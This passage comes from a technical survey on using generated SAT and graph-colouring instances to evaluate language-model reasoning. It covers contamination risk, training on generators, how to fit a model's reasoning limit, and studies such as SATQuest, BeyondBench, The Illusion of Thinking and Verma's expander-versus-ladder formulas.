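            add (F, answer, evidence, conflicts) to yes
        else if answer is "unsatisfiable" and no has room
            check the refutation in evidence with a separate program
            add (F, answer, evidence, conflicts) to no
    return yes and no shuffled together, and unfinished

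PLANTED_FORMULA(n, m, p2, seed)            # p2 from 0 to 0.5
    rng = random number generator started from seed
    p1 = 0.75 - p2/2; p3 = 0.25 - p2/2     # half of all literals true
    A = a random true/false value for each variable
    F = empty list
    repeat m times
        t = 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities p1, p2 and p3
        V = 3 different variables from 1..n, in random order
        T = t of the variables in V, chosen at random
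        for each variable v in V
            choose its sign so that the literal is true under A
            if v is in T, and false under A otherwise
        join the three literals with "or" and add the clause to F
    return F, "satisfiable", A

PLANTED_GRAPH(n, c, k, seed)               # k colours, average degree c
    rng = random number generator started from seed
    C = a random colour from 1..k for each vertex
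    E = empty set
    while E has fewer than c*n/2 edges
        pick two different vertices u and v at random
        if C[u] and C[v] differ, add the edge u-v to E
    return E in random order, "colourable", C
```

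## Contamination: what fresh instances rule out and what they leave

A model cannot have memorised a freshly drawn random formula of moderate size, because there are far too many possible formulas. But it may have been trained on thousands of others from the same generator.

### Counting the formulas

The calculation that gave 960 possible clauses for ten variables gives 9,120 for 20. A formula with 85 different clauses, ignoring their order, is a choice of 85 out of these 9,120:

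C(9120, 85) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁰⁷, or about 10²⁰⁸.

Many of these formulas differ only in the names of the variables or in which value of a variable is called "true". There are 20! × 2²⁰, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴, ways to make such changes to a formula. Even if all the resulting versions count as one, more than 10¹⁸³ formulas remain.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, derive the chance of an overlap between a test and the training data. If a generator can produce M equally likely problems, and the training data contain N random draws from them, the probability that at least one of n test problems is among those draws is about

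1 − e^(−nN/M).

Suppose the training data contain a trillion formulas of this size and the test has 1,000. Then nN/M is 10¹⁵/10²⁰⁸, so the chance of a repeat is about 10⁻¹⁹³.

Very small formulas are less safe from contamination. With four variables, there are only 32 possible clauses and about 566 million formulas with 17 clauses. Roughly 1.5 million remain after merging formulas that differ only in variable names or in flipping a variable's sign throughout, few enough for a training set to include them all.

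The number of seeds also limits how many tests a generator can produce. With fixed parameters, each seed gives one test, so a generator with 32-bit seeds can produce at most 4.3 billion tests, however many formulas exist. If the evaluator publishes one seed and reuses it, anyone can regenerate the test and train on it. The main *BeyondBench* results all use seed 42, and the code is public. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests whether agents can read and edit the weights of neural networks. The paper describes regenerating the networks from fresh seeds, but its reported runs all use seed 0.

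### Why detectors are not enough

An evaluator using a fixed test has to find out whether the model has already seen it. Most detection methods look for signs of memorisation, such as unusually high probabilities for text from the training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tried ten methods on models they had deliberately contaminated.

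They split each of six benchmarks in half and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on one half of each, with answers written by a stronger model. Its average score reached 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after the same training without the test questions. Some detectors worked at this stage. Given one question the model had seen and one it had not, the best detector identified the seen question 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Several simpler detectors were right about 73% of the time.

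Wang and colleagues then trained the model further with reinforcement learning on clean questions. The detectors got worse the longer this training ran. But the model kept most of its advantage. It scored 45.6%, while a model that had gone through both stages without the test questions scored 40.5%.

The detectors failed because the model's probabilities for seen and unseen questions had become more similar. Wang and colleagues trace this to a limit, used in many reinforcement learning methods, on how far a single update can shift the model's probabilities. A simpler training method without the limit preserved the gap between seen and unseen questions, and adding the limit made detection harder again.

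In a second experiment, the researchers gave models that already reasoned well a final round of training on test questions with worked-out reasoning. Almost all the detectors then did little better than guessing. The models had become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind as well as on the ones they had trained on, so little difference was left to detect.

An outsider therefore can't rely on detectors to show that a fixed test is clean. Fresh instances make this check unnecessary, which is a strong argument for generated tests. But the detectors also can't reveal whether a model was trained on other problems from the generator, because the model has never seen the test questions.

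### How a generator becomes a training tool

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. GRPO, the version in most of the experiments below, has the model answer each question several times. It then scores each answer by comparing its reward R with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation.

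Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The right answers then get a score of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and training shifts the model towards the right answers. If all 16 attempts fail, their scores don't differ, so the model has nothing to learn from. A difficulty setting solves this because the trainer can choose instances the model sometimes gets right.

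The features that make a generator good for testing also make it good for training. Stojanovski and colleagues built *REASONING GYM* for training, and *RLVE* (2025) provides 400 more training environments. Both are public, so an evaluator who uses a well-known generator should assume that some models have been trained on it.

### SATQuest

*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a model trains on problems from a SAT generator. The generator draws random clauses until it has an unsatisfiable formula, then flips the signs of literals until the formula becomes satisfiable. The two formulas look almost alike but have different answers.

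The program can present each formula in mathematical notation, in the numeric format that solvers read, or as one of two stories about cookies. In the first story, each variable is a kind of cookie that a chef can make crunchy or chewy, and each clause is a friend who will be happy with any of the cookies on a list. The second story lists the combinations that each friend dislikes.

The training set had 3,000 pairs with three to eight variables, and the test set had 140 pairs with three to 16. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in per cent, before and after different kinds of training. The task in MaxSAT is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The last column shows accuracy on an outside test, DeepMind Mathematics.

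| Training | Finding an assignment, notation | Finding an assignment, story | MaxSAT, notation | Outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 4.4 | 12.9 | 75.7 |
| Assignments, notation | 70.8 | 0.6 | 17.1 | 79.2 |
| Assignments, story | 12.0 | 11.3 | 14.2 | 79.2 |
| MaxSAT, notation | 41.5 | 1.3 | 46.3 | 77.7 |
| Assignments, both wordings | 64.4 | 10.5 | 22.0 | 79.3 |

The skill carried over to larger formulas. Of the 140 test formulas, 60 had eight variables or fewer. Even if the model trained in notation solved all 60, it must have solved at least 48% of the 80 larger ones.

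The improvement did not carry over to the story, where the same model got worse. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters also improved little on the solvers' number format, which is close to ordinary notation. Training on both wordings helped with the story, but only up to 10.5%.

The gain in outside mathematics is real but probably has little to do with search. Training on the story barely improved the model's SAT results but raised its mathematics score as much as training in notation did. On the 2024 AIME competition, a harder outside test, the changes were within the variation between runs.

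### Gains inside and outside the trained family

Other experiments show a similar difference between practised and unpractised tasks, with some exceptions. In *NP-Engine*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on ten optimisation problems, including graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained a model on puzzles from *SATBench*, Wei and colleagues' set of SAT stories, and let it call a solver. They also tested it on Enigmata, a public collection of 36 kinds of puzzle.

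| Experiment | Model | Inside the trained family | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | valid answers: 29.6% → 93.1% | average of five general tests: 50.4% → 53.6% |
| Sun and Meel | Qwen3.5-9B | *SATBench*: 14.1% → 97.2% | Enigmata: 33.9% → 59.9%; AIME 2025: 86.7% → 88.3% |
| Stojanovski and colleagues, algorithmic tasks | Qwen2.5-3B | held-out algorithmic tasks: 52.3% → 59.7% | algebra: 23.8% → 52.9%; geometry: 0.8% → 23.2% |

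The largest gains overstate how much the models learned about reasoning. *SATBench* asks yes/no questions, so guessing should give about 50%. Sun and Meel's untrained model scored 14.1% because fewer than a fifth of its replies contained an answer the program could read, so part of its improvement came from learning the answer format.

The *NP-Engine* figure counts any valid solution, however poor. For example, giving every vertex of a graph its own colour is valid but useless. Li and colleagues also scored quality, with 100% for matching a conventional program and zero for an invalid answer. The trained model's quality score rose from 14.6% to 46.6%. OpenAI's o3 scored 76.9%, although it gave valid answers slightly less often than the trained model.

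Results also depend on the model. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, Qwen2.5-3B gained 9.7 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, but Llama-3.2-3B gained only 1.1. Some transfer was negative, as when training on algebra lowered the score on visual pattern puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%.

### BeyondBench

Srivastava and colleagues designed *BeyondBench* to resist contamination, then tested how well it does. Its 44 tasks are split into an easy suite of arithmetic and simple statistics, a medium suite of number sequences, and a hard suite of puzzles such as SAT, graph colouring, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. When a puzzle has several solutions, a solver lists them all and the program accepts any of them.

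The program also estimates how long an answer will be. If the answer would take up more than 85% of a model's output limit, the program shrinks the problem by a fifth, repeatedly if necessary. This keeps a model from failing just because it reaches its limit. But two models with different limits may then face different problems, which makes their scores harder to compare.

Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models, and newer models have since overtaken the strongest of them. GPT-OSS-120B, the best open-weight model, scored 93% on the easy suite and 59% on the hard one. GPT-5 without tools scored 88% and 50%. Accuracy often collapsed once problems reached a particular size. For instance, models that solved 80–90% of 4 × 4 Sudokus solved fewer than 10% of 9 × 9 ones.

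One paper concludes that older benchmarks overestimate reasoning, because models that scored more than 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, got only about 50% on its generated tasks. But those tasks came from the paper's hard suite, whose problems are quite different from GSM8K's, so the drop may reflect difficulty rather than contamination. Varying the original questions, as *VeRA* does, is a better way to test for contamination.

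In a more informative experiment, they trained five models on 66,000 generated problems and tested them on problems generated from a different seed. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 62% to 89% on the easy suite, from 30% to 68% on the medium suite and from 16% to 29% on the hard suite. By comparison, training the same model directly on the MATH test questions raised its MATH score from 52% to 98%. Fresh instances prevented that kind of memorisation, but practice on similar problems still helped a lot.

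Srivastava and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on the hard suite to the fundamental difficulty of NP-complete problems. This is unconvincing at these sizes. The SAT formulas have at most eight variables, so there are at most 256 assignments to try, and the Tower of Hanoi has a simple known procedure. The training set also averaged only about 1,500 problems per task, and *SATQuest* shows that concentrated practice on one task can achieve much more.

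### Whether practice spoils the test

Srivastava and colleagues count learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning, and say that *BeyondBench* is meant to measure it. *RLVE* similarly argues that training a language model to work through sorting a list may teach it to break up a problem, check its work and backtrack, even though nobody needs a model for the sorting itself. On this view, a model that learned to solve fresh SAT formulas by practising on others has acquired the skill.

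The case against training on the generator is that few evaluators care about random 3-SAT for its own sake. They use it to sample how a model reasons about problems it has not practised, and training on the generator makes that sample unrepresentative. Nwadike and colleagues describe this as task contamination. For example, the *SATQuest* model scored 71% in notation and under 1% on the story, so anyone who saw only the first score would badly overestimate what it had learned.

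Both views can be right. A model that succeeds after practice can still solve 3-SAT formulas of a certain size in a certain format, but its success is weaker evidence that it can reason in general. How much weaker is unclear for the largest models, since the models in these training experiments had between 3 and 20 billion parameters.

In a test of oversight, a solving model trained on the generator may even be useful, because it can supply answers that the overseer could not have found. But an overseer trained on the same generator may look better at checking than it would be on unfamiliar problems.

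### Practices that help

Evaluators can't stop developers from training on a generator, but they can make the practice less useful and its effects easier to see.

- Draw the seed at test time, from a very large range and after the developer has finished training the model. Publishing it afterwards lets others repeat the test. The next round needs a new seed, especially if the model ran on its developer's servers.
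- Keep the parameter ranges private. This stops a developer from practising on exactly the right sizes, but it is weak protection alone, because the *SATQuest* model coped with formulas larger than any it had trained on.
- Change the wording. Even renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses can matter: in an experiment by Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, this cut one model's accuracy by 93 points on average, but not another's. A large gap between wordings suggests that the model has learned a format.
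- Add new families. For *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), GPT-5.4 rewrote 30 of the public Enigmata generators into structurally different variants. Each new family needs its own checks for hardness and label leaks.
- Measure the effect of practice by training a small model on the generator and testing it on every version of the task. The versions where it gains least are the hardest to prepare for.

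## Measuring where models begin to fail

A model's reasoning limit is the problem size at which its accuracy, corrected for guessing, falls to one half. To find it, an evaluator generates new problems of several sizes, counts the correct answers at each size and fits a curve to the results. The limit applies only to the model, problem family, wording and token budget tested.

### Fitting the curve

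Evaluators should measure the crossover for each size and draw that size's instances from it. Small 3-SAT formulas cross over above the threshold for large ones, but small graphs can cross over below it. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (2026), a study of a neural network trained on puzzles, found that half of its random 40-vertex graphs had no three-colouring at an average degree between 4.0 and 4.5, although the threshold for large graphs is near 4.69.

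The next step is to correct for guessing. If a model guesses right with probability g whenever it cannot solve an instance, and its accuracy is a, then the share it really solves is

P = (a − g) / (1 − g).

On a yes/no test with equal numbers of both answers, g is 1/2, so P reaches one half when accuracy is 75%. If the model must produce a satisfying assignment, g is close to zero for all but the smallest formulas.

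A logistic curve describes how P falls with the size n:

P(n) = 1 / (1 + e^((n − L)/s)).

L is the reasoning limit, and s sets how gradually P falls, from 73% at L − s to 27% at L + s.

Suppose a model attempts 40 satisfiable formulas of each of five sizes and must give a satisfying assignment for each formula. These numbers are invented, and real results rarely follow the curve so closely.

| Variables | Right answers out of 40 | Right answers predicted by the fitted curve |
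|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 38.1 |
| 20 | 33 | 33.0 |
| 30 | 21 | 20.8 |
| 40 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.2 |

The values that make these results most likely are L = 30.5 and s = 6.8. When the sizes are spread evenly around the limit, the standard error of L is approximately

s / √(sum of P(1 − P) over all attempts) = 6.8 / √26 = 1.3,

so the 95% interval runs from about 28 to 33 variables. An attempt near the limit adds 0.25 to the sum, while one at 10 variables adds only 0.04. A short first round to find the rough limit, followed by most of the attempts near it, therefore gives a more precise result for the same cost.

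A yes/no test would need about four times as many formulas to reach the same precision, because lucky guesses add noise. With the same underlying curve and number of formulas, the margin of error would grow from 2.6 variables to 5.2.

Utsho and colleagues instead define the limit as the point where accuracy falls most steeply. On a smooth logistic curve, the two definitions give the same point. When only a few sizes are tested and the counts are noisy, the point of steepest fall is less stable. In the example, it lies between 30 and 40 variables, where the number of right answers drops by 13, but one more mistake at 30 variables would move it to between 20 and 30.

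### Choices that move the limit

A model may have a higher limit for verdicts than for witnesses, even after the correction for guessing. Hazra and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, was good at recognising satisfiable formulas but often failed to find a satisfying assignment for the hard ones. Asking for a witness is the stricter test, but only satisfiable formulas have one.

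The token budget that evaluators set can also affect the measured error rate. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025), Heyman and Zylberberg at first allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9,000 tokens for each colouring problem with eight vertices, which cut off 421 of 6,600 answers. When they doubled the budget for those problems, the model finished every one. Without the second run, the smaller budget would have added up to six percentage points to the error rate.

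Models also sometimes give no usable answer, because they refuse, run out of time or write something the program cannot read. In their earlier colouring study, Heyman and Zylberberg counted refusals as neither right nor wrong. This made little difference, because the highest refusal rate for any combination of model and problem was only about 1.5%. Utsho and colleagues put missing and unreadable answers in a separate category, which made up nearly half of the results for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

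The treatment can change the result a lot. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 balanced yes/no questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and leaves 20 blank:

- If the evaluator drops the blanks, accuracy is 75% and the corrected share is 50%.
- If the evaluator counts the blanks as wrong, accuracy is 60% and the corrected share is 20%.
- If the evaluator counts the blanks as unsolved but corrects only the real answers for guessing, the share is (60 − 20)/100 = 40%.

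The last method is the most sensible, because a blank cannot be a lucky guess. The usual correction can produce meaningless scores. For example, it would give −72% to the untrained model that scored 14.1% on *SATBench*, mostly because its replies contained no readable answer.

### Hazra and colleagues: up to ten variables

Hazra and colleagues plotted accuracy against clause density for their roughly 5,000 random formulas with three to ten variables. Some prompts gave the formula as lists of numbers. Others described a group of people ordering food. Each person represented a clause and would be happy if the order included a dish they liked or left out one they disliked. The model had to find an order that pleased everyone or report that none existed.

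The study compared R1 with four ordinary models that do not reason at length before answering: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The ordinary models did well at low and high densities, but their accuracy dropped to about 10% in the hard region between them. Worked examples in the prompt did not help there. R1 did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy regions.

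The ordinary models were also more accurate on formulas with many satisfying assignments, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of satisfying assignments. R1 was almost perfect on 2-SAT and on Horn formulas, another easy type, whose clauses each have at most one unnegated variable. The ordinary models got worse at 2-SAT near its threshold.

Such conclusions can become outdated quickly. In an earlier version of the study, *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo also scored about 10% in the hard region, and concluded that language models are incapable of true reasoning. In the 2025 version, they wrote that R1 showed signs of having learned to reason.

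R1's written reasoning looked much like the work of a solver. It guessed values, worked out what followed and backed up after contradictions, whereas GPT-4o made one choice after another and never went back. R1's mistakes were of a few kinds:

- It stopped before it had explored every branch, and declared a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.
- It overlooked clauses, for example by considering only 47 of 48.
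- After backing up, it treated a variable as if it still had its old value.

Its search was less orderly in the food version, where it had trouble turning the preferences into clauses. The ordinary models sometimes only outlined a method or recommended a SAT solver. When pressed for an answer, they might call a formula unsatisfiable just because it looked complicated.

All of these formulas take little computation to solve. A random assignment usually fails within about eight clauses, so testing all 1,024 assignments for ten variables takes around 8,000 clause checks, and unit propagation reduces the work much further. R1 therefore fails at this size mostly because it makes bookkeeping errors or stops searching too soon.

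The small size also makes the position of the dip hard to interpret, because the crossover for ten variables is well above the threshold of 4.267. Hazra and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining the hard region as the densities where both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas occur. But neighbouring points on their curve can represent different mixes of sizes, since a density of 4.0 includes formulas of every size from three to ten variables, while 4.1 is possible only with ten.

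Guessing could produce much of the same curve. A plausible guess often succeeds at low densities, and at high densities a model can answer "no solution", which Hazra and colleagues suggest models may associate with long inputs. Neither shortcut works at the densities in between. The study is good evidence that R1 did something the ordinary models did not, but it cannot show where R1's search would fail on larger formulas.

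### Colouring, and edges that do not exist

Heyman and Zylberberg's first study used graphs with four to eight vertices and asked each question five times. On colourable eight-vertex graphs that were not easy to colour, every non-reasoning model was wrong more than 60% of the time. The reasoning models did far better, with o1-mini wrong about 16% of the time and R1 about 10.5% on the hardest colourable graphs when the problem was described in mathematical terms.

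Heyman and Zylberberg measured difficulty by running a simple program that colours one vertex at a time and never revises a choice. The reasoning models made more errors on graphs where this program usually failed. The researchers concluded that the models' main weakness was in exploring alternatives.

Heyman and Zylberberg's second study contradicts this. Graphs on which the simple program fails also tend to have more edges, but among graphs with the same number of edges (19 or 20), both models made fewer errors on those where the program usually failed.

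They found another cause in the models' explanations. Most errors were cases where the models called a colourable graph uncolourable, and their reasoning often relied on an edge that was not in the prompt. For three of the combinations they tested, the table shows how many of these false "impossible" answers would have been correct if the invented edges had existed.

| Model | Wording | False "impossible" answers | Correct if the invented edges existed |
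|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | mathematical | 39 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | friends and shirts | 16 | 15 |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta, low effort | mathematical | 143 | 17 |

When models invented an edge in a graph with vertices numbered 0 to 7, they most often invented the one between 6 and 7. In the story version, they usually invented a friendship between the last two people, George and Heather.

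A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also used final answers alone to test whether models make errors because they invent edges. They generated colourable graphs that had no edge between vertices 6 and 7 and would become uncolourable if that edge were added. Almost every model made more errors on these graphs than on other colourable graphs with similar numbers of edges. This is strong evidence that invented edges cause errors.

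More reasoning effort reduced errors. At their highest effort settings, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors in 2,500 attempts each at the eight-vertex problems in mathematical wording. With 12 vertices and six colours, their error rates reached a few per cent. Most of their false "impossible" answers were again consistent with the model having invented an edge, except in Grok's answers to the mathematical wording, where 9 of 24 were.

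A model can therefore score low on graph colouring either because it has trouble keeping track of the question or because it has trouble searching for an answer. An evaluator can use graphs that would become uncolourable if one edge were added to help tell these causes apart.

### Puzzles told as stories

*ZebraLogic*, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2025, generates logic grid puzzles. Clues such as "the doctor lives to the left of the tea drinker" determine who lives in which house. There are (n!)^m ways to fill a grid with n houses and m attributes, so two of each gives four ways and six of each gives 1.4 × 10¹⁷. This number is only a rough guide to difficulty, since one clue can rule out most of the possibilities. Heyman and Zylberberg cite *ZebraLogic* as evidence that models become less accurate as puzzles grow, even though an algorithm could solve all of them.

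For *SATBench*, Wei and colleagues set the difficulty by the number of clauses and had a language model write the stories. They conclude that the benchmark exposes fundamental limits in how models search. But extra clauses also make the story longer, and if the number of variables stays the same, they eventually push the formula past the crossover, where a contradiction is easier to find. Raising the number of variables while keeping each formula at the crossover for its size would be a better way to estimate a reasoning limit.

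### Matched pairs

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen tested larger formulas and showed how misleading plain accuracy can be. They generated 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" at every density, so they were almost always right at 3.5 and almost always wrong from 5.0 upwards. Only GPT-5 gave that answer steadily less often as density rose, but the decline came later and was more gradual than the decline in the actual share of satisfiable formulas.

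When asked, the models also reported how many guesses and conflicts they had needed. A solver's count peaks near the threshold, but the models' reported numbers did not, so they cannot replace a measured conflict count.

Zhang, Chen and Chen then built matched pairs by making small edits to unsatisfiable formulas with densities of 3.5 to 4.0 until each became satisfiable. The edits reversed the sign of a literal, replaced a literal or deleted a clause. A model gets credit only if it classifies both formulas in a pair correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" scores 0% and guessing at random scores 25%, although both get 50% of individual formulas right.

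Each size had 70 pairs. From 25 variables upwards, every model except GPT-5 was about 50% accurate, and those without extended reasoning typically got fewer than 20% of the pairs right. GPT-5 got 79% right at 25 variables. At 50 variables it got 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished in time.

These two results are enough for a rough estimate of GPT-5's reasoning limit. If it solves a share P of the formulas and tosses a coin for the rest, it gets both members of a pair right with probability

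((1 + P)/2)².

A score of 79% then means that P is 78%, and a score of 35% means that P is 18%. The logistic curve through these two points crosses 50% at about 36 variables.

The 35% must refer to finished runs, since a model that finishes a fifth of its runs cannot get more than 20% of all pairs right. If the unfinished runs count as unsolved, P at 50 variables drops from 18% to about 4%, but the estimated limit falls only from 36 to 32. Two sizes are too few for a reliable fit, but the example shows that how timeouts are counted can affect the estimated limit less than the score at any one size.

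The estimate also depends on the kind of formula. Few formulas with densities between 3.5 and 4.0 are unsatisfiable, and those few may contain a small group of clauses that contradict one another. The limit could be lower at the crossover.

Where a model begins to fail also depends on the form of the question. Zhang, Chen and Chen translated the same pairs into vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether a given number of vertices can touch every edge of a graph. GPT-5's score at 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%. Its score on 2-SAT stayed high up to 50 variables, so the number of variables alone did not make it fail.

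GPT-5 was also tested on graph colouring, using pairs of 30-vertex graphs from a public collection. It was right on 77% of the graphs and on both members of 60% of the pairs. The 60% is very close to the 59% (0.77²) expected if its answers within a pair are independent, as the coin-toss calculation assumes. Corrected for guessing, its 77% accuracy becomes 54%, which puts its limit for these graphs at slightly over 30 vertices.

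### The Illusion of Thinking

A longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake. The best-known dispute about reasoning limits is largely about this effect. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size and a budget of up to 64,000 tokens. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond some size.

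In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at around eight. Shojaee and colleagues saw two further signs of a basic limit. Models wrote less reasoning as they approached the size where they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left, and giving them the algorithm did not help.

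Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi mainly makes the solution longer. The algorithm stays the same, but the shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. Utsho and colleagues point out that if a model gets each move right with probability p, it gets the whole solution right with a probability of about p raised to the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Success if each move is 99.9% reliable | Success if each move is 99.99% reliable |
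|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 66% |

When accuracy is plotted against the number of disks, a small, constant error rate per move is enough to produce a sudden collapse. The collapse is therefore not evidence that the reasoning becomes sharply harder. Making each move ten times as reliable raises the limit by only about 3.3 disks.

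*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the failures reflect the length of the solutions, and notes that models can write a short program that produces all the moves. It also concedes that most models fail before nine disks, well within their token limits. At ten tokens per move, the answer for eight disks takes about 2,600 tokens. The comment attributes these failures to models choosing to stop early, possibly because they misjudge how much they can write. Final answers alone can't show whether a model chose to stop or was unable to continue.

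The length of a solution does not fully explain where models fail. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and typically broke a rule after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of the larger versions. Puzzles with more than three pairs used a boat that holds three people, which makes the crossing impossible for six or more pairs, so a score of zero on those puzzles would not measure the model's ability.

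Later experiments tried to separate response length from difficulty. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that each reply was short. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used at most eight disks and allowed 30,000 tokens, enough that the token budget was not the main constraint.

Satisfiability and graph colouring mostly avoid the problem of answers growing much longer as instances get harder. A solution for 50 variables is a list of 50 values, and one for 100 variables is only twice as long. The reasoning before the answer may still grow quickly, but that growth comes from the search the test is meant to measure.

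### Results from 2026

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their limits are now mainly of historical interest. In the April 2026 study by Utsho and colleagues, most of the six models failed SAT problems from the third difficulty level onwards, but GPT-5 Pro solved them up to the sixth. GPT-5 Pro's accuracy never fell to one half, so the test gives only a lower bound on its limit. Only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed accurate on medium-sized colouring problems.

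*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (October 2026) tests a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It pairs NP-complete problems with problems in P and uses several language-model agents to rewrite them into harder versions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the problems in P but only 68.4% of the NP-complete ones. All 12 models tested did worse on the NP-complete problems, by between 9 and 54 percentage points.

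Two open models that were much weaker overall, Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Medium-3.5, had the best scores on the SAT and clique problems. GPT-5.6 Sol still made many errors on NP-complete problems, but the averages combine different problems at whatever difficulty the rewriting produced, so they do not show the number of variables or vertices at which it began to fail.

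## Whether instances hard for solvers are hard for models

Random formulas near the crossover take a solver longest, and language models often get less accurate there too, but possibly for a different reason. Search cost in random formulas depends closely on clause density, which a model can estimate from the prompt without searching. A model that only guesses from density will also be less accurate near the crossover.

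To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator needs formulas with about the same density but very different search costs.

### Expanders and ladders

Verma built such formulas from Tseitin's contradictory parity equations, which have no short resolution refutation when the underlying graph is an expander. One set used random graphs with three edges at every vertex. Such graphs are almost always expanders. The other set used ladder graphs, which are two parallel paths joined by rungs.

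An equation over three edges rules out four of the eight ways to set them, so each vertex with three edges contributes four clauses of three literals. An expander with 20 vertices gives 30 variables and 80 clauses, a density of 2.67 clauses per variable. A ladder with 20 vertices gives only 28 variables and 72 clauses, a density of 2.57, because its four corners have two edges each.

Both kinds of formula are unsatisfiable, but the ladder formulas are much easier to refute. Adding the equations of neighbouring vertices cancels the edges they share. On a ladder, a solver can start at one end and add one vertex at a time, and the running total never involves more than three edges. On an expander, the total soon involves a number of edges proportional to the size of the graph. A parity equation over w variables takes 2^(w−1) clauses to write, so an equation over ten edges needs 512.

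The table shows the median conflict count for Glucose, a clause-learning solver. The ladders have about two fewer variables than the first column shows. The last column is the mean count for expanders divided by the mean count for ladders.

| Variables | Expander | Ladder | Random unsatisfiable, density 6 | Ratio of means, expander to ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.5 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 18 | 68.5 | 20 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
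| 24 | 113 | 33 | 11 | 3.6 |
| 36 | 550 | 59 | 16.5 | 10.2 |
| 48 | 2,551 | 84 | 25.5 | 28.5 |
| 60 | 5,550 | 117 | 43.5 | 51.4 |

Five other solvers also found the expanders harder. From 36 variables upwards, their ratios ranged from 7 to 227.

### The models' verdicts

Verma gave the same 243 formulas to Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, none of which is a dedicated reasoning model. The formulas were 60 expanders, 60 ladders, 60 random unsatisfiable formulas, 60 random satisfiable ones with a density of about 3, and three pigeonhole formulas. The models had to say whether each formula was satisfiable, and a missing verdict counted as wrong.

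| Right answers (%) | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random satisfiable | 92 | 100 | 38 |
| Expander | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Ladder | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random unsatisfiable | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Ladder minus expander, before rounding | +20 | −32 | +17 |

Two of the three models did better on ladders and one did much worse, whereas all three would have done better if search cost determined accuracy. The gap for the three together was only 1.7 points, well within chance (p = 0.74). Among the unsatisfiable formulas, right answers were even slightly more common on those with higher conflict counts (a correlation of +0.15).

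Density did not explain the results either. A model that relied on it would have called the formulas at density 6 unsatisfiable, but all three models usually failed to. Llama 4 called almost every random formula satisfiable at both density 3 and density 6.

These results are good evidence against using conflict counts as a ready-made difficulty scale for models like these. They are weaker evidence on whether the amount of search a formula requires matters to a model that does search. The expander and ladder formulas are all unsatisfiable, so a model's accuracy on them is the share it calls unsatisfiable. That share could differ between the two families even if the model refuted none of the formulas, and most of the scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing.

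The formulas given to the models were also small, with only 12 to 30 variables. At 12 to 24 variables, Glucose needed only three to four times as many conflicts on the expanders as on the ladders. The 51-fold difference occurs at about 60 variables, where Verma expected the models' accuracy to be near its floor. A stronger test would use 60-variable formulas and a model that can still solve some of them.

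A fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, gave no readable verdict on 189 of the 243 formulas, so Verma left it out of the main analysis. Mistral gave none on 29% of the formulas overall and 58% of the random satisfiable ones, which explains its low score on the latter. The ladders contain eight two-literal clauses that the expanders lack, so a model could be responding to this visible difference rather than to the length of the proof.

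### Changing the names

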